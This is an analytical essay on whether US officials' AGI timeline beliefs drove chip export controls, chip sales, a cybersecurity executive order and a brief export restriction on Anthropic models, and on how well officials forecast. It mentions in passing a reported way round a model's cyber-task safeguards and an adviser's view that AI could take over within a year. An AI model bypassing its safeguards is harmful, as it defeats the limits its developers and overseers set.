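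Nathan Labenz put a similar point to Sullivan on The Cognitive Revolution. He expected the controls to limit China's AI if *AI 2027* was about right, but was less sure they would if there was still no AGI in 2030. Sullivan defended the controls by saying it's common sense not to give a serious competitor something it can use to build weapons and intelligence systems. That reason applies on any timeline, although it leaves out the downside of pushing China to make its own chips. Tarun Chhabra, who was in Buchanan's group and now works at Anthropic, seems to have a shorter period in mind. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, he describes hardware as America's advantage "for the next several years".

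Competition with China would probably have been reason enough for most of the policy's supporters. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) reports that both parties in Congress cheered the controls and that Republicans wanted more of them. Few of those politicians had said anything about when AGI would arrive. The government kept tightening the rules until January 2025, which would fit with officials expecting AGI sooner, though some of the later rules corrected earlier mistakes. Buchanan said, for example, that the measure of chip performance officials adopted in 2023 was the one they should have used in 2022.

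Beliefs about when AGI would arrive had no detectable influence on the October 2022 export controls. The controls, or at least the parts aimed at AI chips, probably depended on the belief that more computing power makes better AI.

Three sources make a serious case against this verdict. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that the controls followed from a shift in Washington's worries, from misuse of AI in general to the prospect that China might "get to AGI first". CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that the controls are about advanced AI, not chips. Briefly's *Did America just lose the AI race to China?*, a digest of other outlets' reporting, says that in 2022 Sullivan ran a Situation Room exercise on an AI arms race with China that included the possible arrival of AGI.

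The exercise is the most interesting of these because it would mean that senior officials had at least considered AGI in the year they imposed the controls. But the digest doesn't specify whether it took place before October, and the results are classified. Even if the exercise came first, it would show only that AGI was one of several possibilities officials considered, along with trade wars and military conflicts. If the records show that officials compared the controls' value with and without AGI arriving by a particular year, the verdict should change to "contributory".

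### The AI diffusion rule

There is a better case that beliefs about AGI's timing influenced the AI diffusion rule, Biden's last major chip measure. The Commerce Department published it in January 2025, five days before he left office. The rule sorted all countries into three tiers, whereas the 2022 controls were mainly about China.

| Tier | Countries | Limit on advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
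| 1 | The United States and 18 allies, such as Britain and Japan | Almost none |
| 2 | Most other countries, including India, Poland and Saudi Arabia | About 50,000 Nvidia H100s or equivalent per country from 2025 through 2027, with more for approved data center operators |
| 3 | China, Russia and others under American arms embargoes | Effectively no sales |

The rule also required a license to export the weights (the learned numbers that make a model work) of the most powerful closed models. This requirement applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in Biden's 2023 executive order.

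A country in the middle tier, limited to 50,000 chips, could still have trained a model large enough for the rule to treat as sensitive. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second, so 50,000 of them running at 40% of that speed would do 2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second and reach the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in about 58 days. The country would have had more trouble keeping up afterwards. *Securing the AGI Laurel* puts the number of chips used to train GPT-4 at about 25,000 and cites estimates that the number could rise to millions by 2030.

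These terms make the most sense to someone who expects the largest training runs of the next few years to be extremely important. Poland and India aren't enemies of the United States, and rationing chips to them through 2027 has little point if AI will take decades to change the balance of power. Restricting model weights also implies that a single model could be valuable enough to treat like a weapons design. Programmable Mutter's *America's plan to control global AI*, written in the rule's first weeks, lists a "bet on AGI" among the beliefs behind the American approach.

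The order of events is also consistent with this. Chris McGuire, who worked on AI and chips in Biden's White House, recalls in Schneider (2026), *Emergency Pod*, that officials spent a year discussing the rule, so they would have been working on it through most of 2024, when Sullivan was hearing from experts who expected dramatic progress within the decade. Sullivan also told The Cognitive Revolution that large language models changed officials' thinking about "what exactly is inside the yard", his term for the small set of technologies America should keep from China.

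Another reason McGuire gives for wanting a large lead is that regulating powerful AI at home is difficult, and a government well ahead of China can take its time and correct its mistakes. He compares governments without a lead to students who do all their homework the night before. This argument assumes AI that needs regulation will arrive fairly soon, but it doesn't depend on a particular year.

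Trump's Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The department said the rule would burden companies, hold back innovation and insult countries in the second tier. New officials had replaced the old ones, but these reasons don't show that different beliefs about timing led to the different policy. Officials who expected AGI in 2028 could have agreed with every reason, particularly if they wanted allies to build on American technology before China offered an alternative.

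A belief that very powerful AI might be close probably contributed to the diffusion rule, although no official has said so directly. The best argument against this is that officials had enough ordinary reasons for the rule. Smugglers were moving chips to China through third countries, and Sullivan didn't want America to depend on the Persian Gulf for computing power. A three-year limit might also reflect how quickly chips go out of date. These reasons explain why officials wanted some kind of rule, but they explain less well why it covered most of the world at once or included the models themselves.

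### The H20 and the H200

Nvidia designed the H20, a weaker chip for China, to comply with Biden's rules. Trump's Commerce Department restricted it in April 2025, then said in July that it would allow sales again. That December, Trump said he would also approve sales of the H200, a much more powerful chip, and in January 2026 the department began considering applications for it case by case.

Sullivan objected to both decisions. Shortly after the Action Plan came out, he told The Cognitive Revolution that there was a "dissonance" between the plan's goal of denying China high-end computing power and the decision to sell it H20s. He told the New York Times that the H200 decision was "nuts", according to Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen*.

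His charge is fair for the H200. It's a bit awkward for the H20, because his own administration had allowed Nvidia to sell that chip to China until the day it left office. The Trump administration made its H20 decision and published its plan in the same month, and the conflict between the two shows that a published strategy may be a poor guide to policy.

The Brookings article makes the clearest argument for a link with timelines. It argues that the critics' case depends on superintelligence being imminent, and that if it isn't, the controls may do little except shut American companies out of a huge market. The article also said that AI progress had plateaued. That claim has held up poorly, since six months later the government restricted a model because of what it could do, but the argument about timelines is reasonable.

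Trump's advisers David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan publicly dismissed near-term AGI in August 2025, four months before the H200 announcement, so their skepticism could have influenced that decision. The H20 decision in July came before their posts, although they may well have already held the same views.

But commercial interest explains the decisions at least as well. Trump asked for 15% of the revenue from H20 sales to China and 25% from H200 sales. Phenomenal World (2025) notes that when the administration took comments on its AI strategy in March 2025, no major technology company dared to suggest selling China the best American hardware. It argues that the companies later started looking abroad because they could profit no further from the controls. There was also a strategic argument that selling would keep China dependent on American chips and lead it to put less effort into its own.

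The administrations are harder to compare because who makes the decisions also changed. Ball told Statecraft that under Trump, the attitude to such rules is usually, "That's Commerce's rule and we're going to let Commerce do it." If Biden's White House staff could press for controls and Trump's mostly couldn't, policy might have loosened even if both groups expected AGI at the same time. Ball expected a "Cognitive Boeing 737" by 2030 and worked in the White House when the administration made the H20 decision, so we can't infer his beliefs from the sales.

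Beliefs about when AGI will arrive had no detectable effect on the chip sales. The strongest argument against this conclusion is that approving the sales would be very strange for people who expected AGI by 2028 and thought computing power would decide who got it first. This is good evidence that the decision-makers weren't acting on such a belief, but it doesn't show that disbelief in AGI led them to sell, because people who had never thought about AGI would have found the revenue just as attractive.

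### Mythos and the cybersecurity order

In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. Officials had known about it since February, according to The Daily Beast's *Secret White House Rift Leaks After Trump's Sudden U-Turn*, which relays reporting by Politico. By the release, they were worried about power grids, banks and other critical systems, and they began holding high-level meetings with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

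The meetings led to a planned executive order under which companies would let the government examine new models before release. Trump was due to sign it on May 21 but postponed the signing because he disliked "certain aspects" of the order. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, reports that Sacks and industry leaders had called Trump before he postponed it.

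Trump signed a narrower version on June 2. Earlier drafts had given the government 90 days of early access, but the final text gave it 30, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The White House's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. It also required them to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, in consultation with others, according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026).

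Some officials had publicly compared the planned system to an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves medicines. But Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* notes that both the May draft and the final text rule out using the order to create mandatory licensing.

These decisions show little sign of any belief about AGI. The policy came after a particular AI model, and the order covers cyber abilities that officials could already test. The order's threshold is a level of ability, so it works whether the next dangerous model comes in two months or ten years. The cut from 90 days to 30 looks more like a result of commercial pressure than of a change in anyone's forecast.

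The strongest evidence that beliefs about timing shaped the order is that it set up a permanent process for models nobody had built yet. If officials had thought Mythos was about as good as AI would get, they could have dealt with only that model and a few rivals. They evidently expected more capable models to follow, perhaps within months, and that forecast probably contributed to the order's design. But the forecast was about hacking, and any official who had followed recent releases could have made it without an opinion on AGI, so any effect of beliefs about AGI's arrival is undetectable.

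### Eighteen days without Fable

On June 9, a week after Trump signed the order, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Three days later the Commerce Department sent the company an "is-informed" letter, a notice that a particular company needs a license for a particular export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter covered Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and applied to every foreign person in the world, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

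The company couldn't easily check every user's nationality, so it turned the models off for everyone, including Americans. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the requirement as the first known American use of export control powers in this way. The department withdrew it on June 30, after 18 days, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

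Ball says the controls came with about 90 minutes' notice. That figure is his, but other accounts agree that events moved very quickly. Schneider says the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., a day after the head of Amazon reportedly phoned the administration about ways around the model's safeguards.

The government's stated reason was a fear that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick seen by Reuters (2026). Anthropic said the concern was a narrow method of bypassing Fable's limits on cyber tasks. Ball told The Cognitive Revolution that he saw real security concerns, some politics, and officials who knew little about frontier AI. The administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic over military use of the company's models.

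The speed of the restrictions doesn't suggest a plan based on a forecast. On June 2 Trump gave agencies 60 days to decide which models were dangerous enough to cover, but on June 12 Lutnick restricted two models before the agencies had finished. He used a different law, so he didn't break the order's promise of a voluntary system, but companies had little reason to expect both policies within two weeks. The quick reversal also suggests that the reason was a specific security problem rather than a belief that AGI was near, since nothing obvious happened in the 18 days before the reversal to make AGI seem further away.

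The effect of any belief about AGI is again undetectable in the decision to cut off users in Canada and Britain to keep a model away from China. Arguably, only people who thought AI was becoming a decisive strategic technology would go that far, and Lutnick may well have thought so. But he could have reached that view by looking at what Fable could do that week.

### Demonstrations and forecasts

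Ball attributes this to the most senior officials being "fundamentally very reactive". He told The Cognitive Revolution that a cabinet secretary faced with Mythos doesn't ask what the Action Plan recommends. He described about 20 people improvising a system of AI governance, 15 of whom had little background in the subject.

Ball had reasons to be annoyed with officials. He wrote the plan they ignored, and he was about to join OpenAI, whose competitors they had restricted and whose own models they might one day restrict. But McGuire, who worked for the other party, gave much the same account. He told Schneider that Mythos caused a "sea change" in Washington and that the administration's moves were "very reactive and fairly chaotic". He thought the hands-off policy had ended about four months before their June conversation, around February, when officials first learned of the model.

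The plan had warned in July 2025 that the strongest models might soon pose new cyber risks, and Ball says he expected models with such abilities in late 2025 or early 2026. The warning was roughly right, but senior officials didn't act with urgency until nine months later, when they scrambled to respond to a model that could break into computers. By September they had been meeting almost daily for months to discuss possible guardrails, according to Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (2026).

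Sullivan told The Cognitive Revolution that live demonstrations early in his time in office affected him more than descriptions of what language models could do. He expects Congress to act only after real harm, such as job losses in important industries or another country's military breakthrough.

The 2022 chip controls are the main exception. Buchanan's group persuaded the government to act on a trend before most people had heard of it, though they had also seen demonstrations, including GPT-3 in 2020. A senior official, Sullivan, turned their argument into policy. Ball had no such backer, and he left the White House a month after publishing his argument. Forecasts can affect policy, but unlike a frightening model, they seem to need a senior official's support to do so.

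Mythos could also have changed what officials expected from AI in general. If it convinced some of them that AGI was near, then a belief about timing did affect policy in 2026, even though an event caused the belief. Policy changes unrelated to hacking would be evidence of such a belief. For example, an official newly convinced that AGI was coming by 2029 would probably want to revisit chip sales to China, since the chips could help a rival build it. But McGuire complained in June that the administration was keeping American models from Canadians while loopholes it had created still let the chips used to make those models go to China. The administration had hurriedly closed one loophole, but another remained open. On this evidence, senior officials had become much more worried about what AI could already do, but not clearly about how soon AGI would arrive.

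## What officials' expectations are worth as forecasts

Officials' forecasts about AGI deserve extra weight if officials see evidence that outside forecasters don't, or if they are better at judging the evidence everyone has. There isn't much sign of either, although officials probably know more about a few things that affect the timing.

### What officials see

Buchanan told Klein about trend lines and laboratories that urged him to prepare. Sullivan gave The Cognitive Revolution a longer list of the people and material he had consulted. Their sources vary widely in how much they depend on the AI companies.

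| Source | What it can add about timing | Independent of the companies? |
|---|---|---|
| Heads of the laboratories | Plans and results the public hasn't seen | No |
| Demonstrations | What a model can do today | Partly: a company built the model, but someone else can choose the task |
| Investors | Where the money is going | Not if they own shares in the companies |
| Academics and skeptical technologists | Reasons progress might slow down | Mostly |
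| Security and intelligence agencies | What foreign laboratories are doing | Yes |
| Trend lines | How fast performance has risen | Depends on who measured it |
| *AI 2027* | A detailed account of very fast progress | Mostly, since an outside group wrote it |

Intelligence is the one source here that outsiders can't get at all. But when Sullivan described his work with the security agencies, he talked about getting them to use AI faster, not about any forecast they had given him. Intelligence on China could show that a rival is catching up. It would be little help in judging how close the leading companies are to AGI, because those companies are American.

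The best private evidence is probably inside those companies. In 2026, Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit that measures AI abilities, examine its internal data and interview its staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic then redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints a defense of the redactions by Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, who wrote that the details could help other developers go faster. He also wrote that "external observers and policy makers" have trouble seeing how quickly research is speeding up.

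Government testing only partly solves this. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training a model in July and still had not released it when METR published in November. Under Trump's cybersecurity order, companies can volunteer a model for testing 30 days before release. Government testers might therefore first see such a model months after the company's researchers began using it.

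A laboratory head can describe unreleased models to an official in private, but this may add little to what the companies say in public. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was puzzled that METR's findings surprised so many people, since the laboratories were "already shouting from the rooftops" that progress was very fast. If he's right, anyone who believed the companies' public statements already had most of the information Buchanan was getting in his office.

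Officials should know more than outsiders about chip supplies, electricity permits and whether the government is likely to slow the laboratories down, all of which affect when AGI arrives. Buchanan could reasonably have drawn on that knowledge, but the reasons he gave Klein were about technical progress, where he had no obvious advantage over a well-read outsider.

### Three witnesses and one briefing

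Several former officials who say the same thing sound more convincing than one. Whether they should depends on how they came to believe it.

Suppose you think there is a 20% chance of AGI by 2029, or odds of 1 to 4. Three former officials then say on podcasts that they expect it by that year. Each is twice as likely to say this if AGI is close as if it isn't, so each statement should double your odds.

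If the first official studied trends in computing power, the second tested models and the third read intelligence on foreign laboratories, their testimonies are roughly independent. Each one then doubles your odds, which start at 1:4 and become 2:4, 4:4 and finally 8:4. Your probability rises from 20% to 33%, 50% and about 67%.

But suppose all three are repeating what a laboratory head told them at the same briefing. Their statements then count as one piece of evidence, so the odds double only once, to 2 to 4, and your probability should be about 33%. If you don't know about the briefing, you will go to 67%, twice what the evidence supports.

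Real cases are usually somewhere in between. If the second and third officials each checked the briefing against a little evidence of their own, enough to multiply the odds by 1.25, the probability rises to about 44%. Buchanan may have used trend lines to check what the laboratories told him, but he didn't give enough detail to put a number on it. Sullivan did better, because he phoned technologists to ask how realistic *AI 2027* was. They disagreed, which left him less certain than a single briefing might have.

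The doubling also assumes that the laboratory head would have been less alarming if AGI were far away. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* gives some reason to doubt this. It reports that Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, acknowledged that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take the technology more seriously. If he would have used the same language whether AGI was near or far, that language shouldn't change anyone's odds.

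That is probably too harsh on Hassabis. The admission is the reporter's paraphrase, and it concerns his language, not his dates. A person can sincerely expect AGI soon and also choose words that will get a minister's attention. But neither an official who repeats the warning a year later nor the official's listeners will know how much of it was for effect. The sources the Commission listed for von der Leyen's date, mostly chief executives, have the same weakness.

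### How well security officials judge odds

Officials might still be worth listening to if years of dealing with uncertain evidence had made them good at judging odds. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman tested this on 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners.

The officials were students at four military colleges in Canada, Norway, the United States and the NATO system. Countries send officers who are about to become colonels to these colleges, as well as diplomats and intelligence staff. Each official estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true. Most statements were about current facts. For example, one was about whether NATO's members spend more on defense than the rest of the world combined. Others were about future events, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would declare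 a ceasefire by the end of 2022. Friedman collected 63,130 answers, and the main results come from the 50,408 that officials gave as percentages.

The officials were badly overconfident. Statements they gave a 90% chance of being true were true 57% of the time, and those they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. Even when they claimed to be completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

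Friedman also gave each official a Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0. A lower score is better. An official who says 90% about 100 statements, of which 57 are true, scores 0.01 on each true statement and 0.81 on each false one, for an average of 0.354. Saying 50% every time would have scored 0.25. The average official in the study scored 0.280, and most would have done better by saying 50% every time.

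The statements officials considered more likely were true more often, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit of this knowledge. The overconfidence seems fairly easy to reduce. Friedman had a randomly chosen group of officials spend two minutes reading about how overconfident earlier participants had been, and they scored 0.274, against 0.291 for the others (lower is better).

Friedman also asked some officials for the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others for the chance that ISIS had killed more. The two averages should add up to 100%. Across 280 such pairs they added up to 110%, which suggests that people find it easier to imagine how a statement might be true than how it might be false. This result is directly relevant to AGI interviews such as Klein's with Buchanan, in which they spent most of an hour imagining a world where AGI was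 coming soon. Friedman recommends dividing the odds among several possible outcomes. Sullivan and Feldman do something similar with their eight worlds, but they don't assign odds.

These figures may not apply to Buchanan. The questions weren't about AI, the participants answered quickly, and a White House adviser who has followed one subject for years may do better than a colonel filling in a survey. Carefully considered professional forecasts can even be underconfident. Friedman cites an earlier study that found this in 1,514 forecasts by a Canadian intelligence unit.

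Still, his advice to treat "likely" as closer to 60% than 90% seems sensible here. It would put Buchanan's "quite likely" a little below the range Kent's chart gives it. The same correction applies to Krishnan, who said that near-term AGI had been disproven, because officials in the study who gave a statement almost no chance were also wrong far too often.

### Where the forecasts stand in late 2026

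Buchanan's forecast runs until Trump's term ends on January 20, 2029, so it is still unresolved. Several prominent forecasters have moved towards it since he spoke, but they aren't all forecasting the same thing.

| Forecaster | What they expect | When | How likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buchanan, March 2025 | Something like AGI, able to do at least key parts of demanding jobs | By January 2029 | "Quite likely" |
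| Hassabis, October 2026 | A system with the full cognitive range of the human brain | Within two to three years | No figure |
| OpenAI, 2026 | An AI researcher that can advance deep learning and alignment | By March 2028 | A target, with no odds |
| *AI 2027* team, November 2026 | AI researchers good enough to replace all of a company's human ones | During 2027 | Likely, if nobody deliberately slows down |
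| *AI 2027* team, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | Before 2028 | 35–65% |
| Mowshowitz, November 2026 | AI researchers good enough to replace all of a company's human ones | During 2027 | Under 50% |

Hassabis's standard for AGI is much higher than Buchanan's. Mint's *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically* reports that he means a system with all of the brain's capabilities. His range runs from about October 2028 to October 2029, so only the first three months fall inside Buchanan's window. The two forecasts are compatible, since the less capable system that Buchanan described could come first. Hassabis has also shortened his forecast quickly. In December 2025, according to Tom's Guide, he was still saying five to ten years.

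The *AI 2027* team has revised its forecasts in both directions. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reports that at the end of 2025 the team pushed its dates back, forecasting superintelligence in 2034. By April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead shortened the team's timelines slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and admitted that their original method had "huge weaknesses".

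Then METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, mostly because of AI's own contribution to research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now expect AI to replace human researchers in 2027, and they give METR's report as the biggest reason. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had put the chance of AI speeding up progress this much by November at less than 4%. If AI that beats top experts arrives when they forecast, Buchanan's prediction will have come true a year before its deadline.

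Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* describes many other people who reconsidered their timelines because of the same report. One is Paul Christiano, the government adviser who joined OpenAI's board in September. He now thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months, and he wants a pause. These public forecasts have the same problem as the briefings. METR reached its own conclusions, but Anthropic supplied the data, and a dozen forecasters who changed their minds after reading one report don't provide a dozen new pieces of evidence.

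Other company data suggest slower progress. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that records of real work inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks than the popular forecasts imply. He says that between June and October, the length of task OpenAI's systems could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* predicted. He used little or no data from Anthropic, which he says has released less detail, while METR studied only Anthropic, so both could be right about the companies they studied. Naam's argument is a good reason to doubt forecasts of 2027, but a weaker reason to doubt Buchanan, who allowed more time for less capable AI.

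The AI Now Institute cites a survey in which researchers were asked whether scaling would produce AGI, not when AGI would arrive, so the survey doesn't help predict a date.

### How to score the officials

Buchanan's forecast is vague enough that his admirers and critics could argue indefinitely about whether it came true. He expected systems that could do "key parts of" demanding jobs, and on the loosest reading he is already right, because some AI can clearly do key parts of some demanding jobs. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic employees who use its best internal model say it makes them about 12 times as productive, on average, though these are informal self-reports from people at an AI company. On the strictest reading, AI would have to meet the full definition of AGI by January 2029, which Buchanan himself wasn't sure would happen.

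A fair test of Buchanan's prediction would fix its meaning in advance. For example, it could cover 20 kinds of demanding desk work, such as tax advice, contract drafting and statistical analysis. In January 2029, the best available model and a group of experienced professionals would get the same week-long assignments, and experts would grade the results without knowing who did what. Buchanan would be right if the model matched the typical professional in at least 15 of the 20, and wrong if it did so in five or fewer. Any result in between would be inconclusive. These thresholds are arbitrary, but announcing them beforehand matters more than choosing the most reasonable ones.

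The test would also need rules for two cases. A laboratory might have a model that passes but keep it for internal use. Or the companies might agree to slow down, in which case AGI could fail to arrive even though Buchanan had read the trend correctly. *AI 2027* excludes a deliberate slowdown from its forecast, but Buchanan made no such exception, so as he worded his forecast, a slowdown that delayed AGI past January 2029 would make him wrong.

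The other officials are harder to score. Sullivan's "distinct possibility" is reasonable whether or not AGI arrives by 2030, so he can't claim much credit for foresight if it does. Krishnan ruled out AGI "any time soon" without saying when "soon" ends. Ball gave a range, 2027 to 2030, and "high conviction" is a fairly clear indication of the odds. But we would have to agree on what counts as a "Cognitive Boeing 737", and people impressed by today's agents may say that one already exists.

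Even a perfect test of one forecast wouldn't show whether Buchanan is a good forecaster. If "quite likely" means 75%, a well-calibrated person who makes such forecasts will be wrong a quarter of the time. Friedman makes this point about a general who gives himself a 70% chance of winning a battle and loses. We would need many of the general's predictions to tell bad judgment from bad luck.

Adding more officials helps less than it might seem, because their AGI forecasts all depend on the same event. If 20 former officials say "75% by 2029" and AGI arrives in 2028, all 20 will seem to have good judgment, including those who were repeating a briefing. To show which of them do, the officials would have to forecast many smaller events with nearer dates, such as whether a model will pass a given cyber test by June or whether Congress will pass an AI law next year. Ball's expectation, a few months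 ahead, of frightening cyber abilities by about the end of 2025 is the kind of forecast that would help. But he described it in an interview after the event, and it counts for much more if he also wrote it down beforehand.
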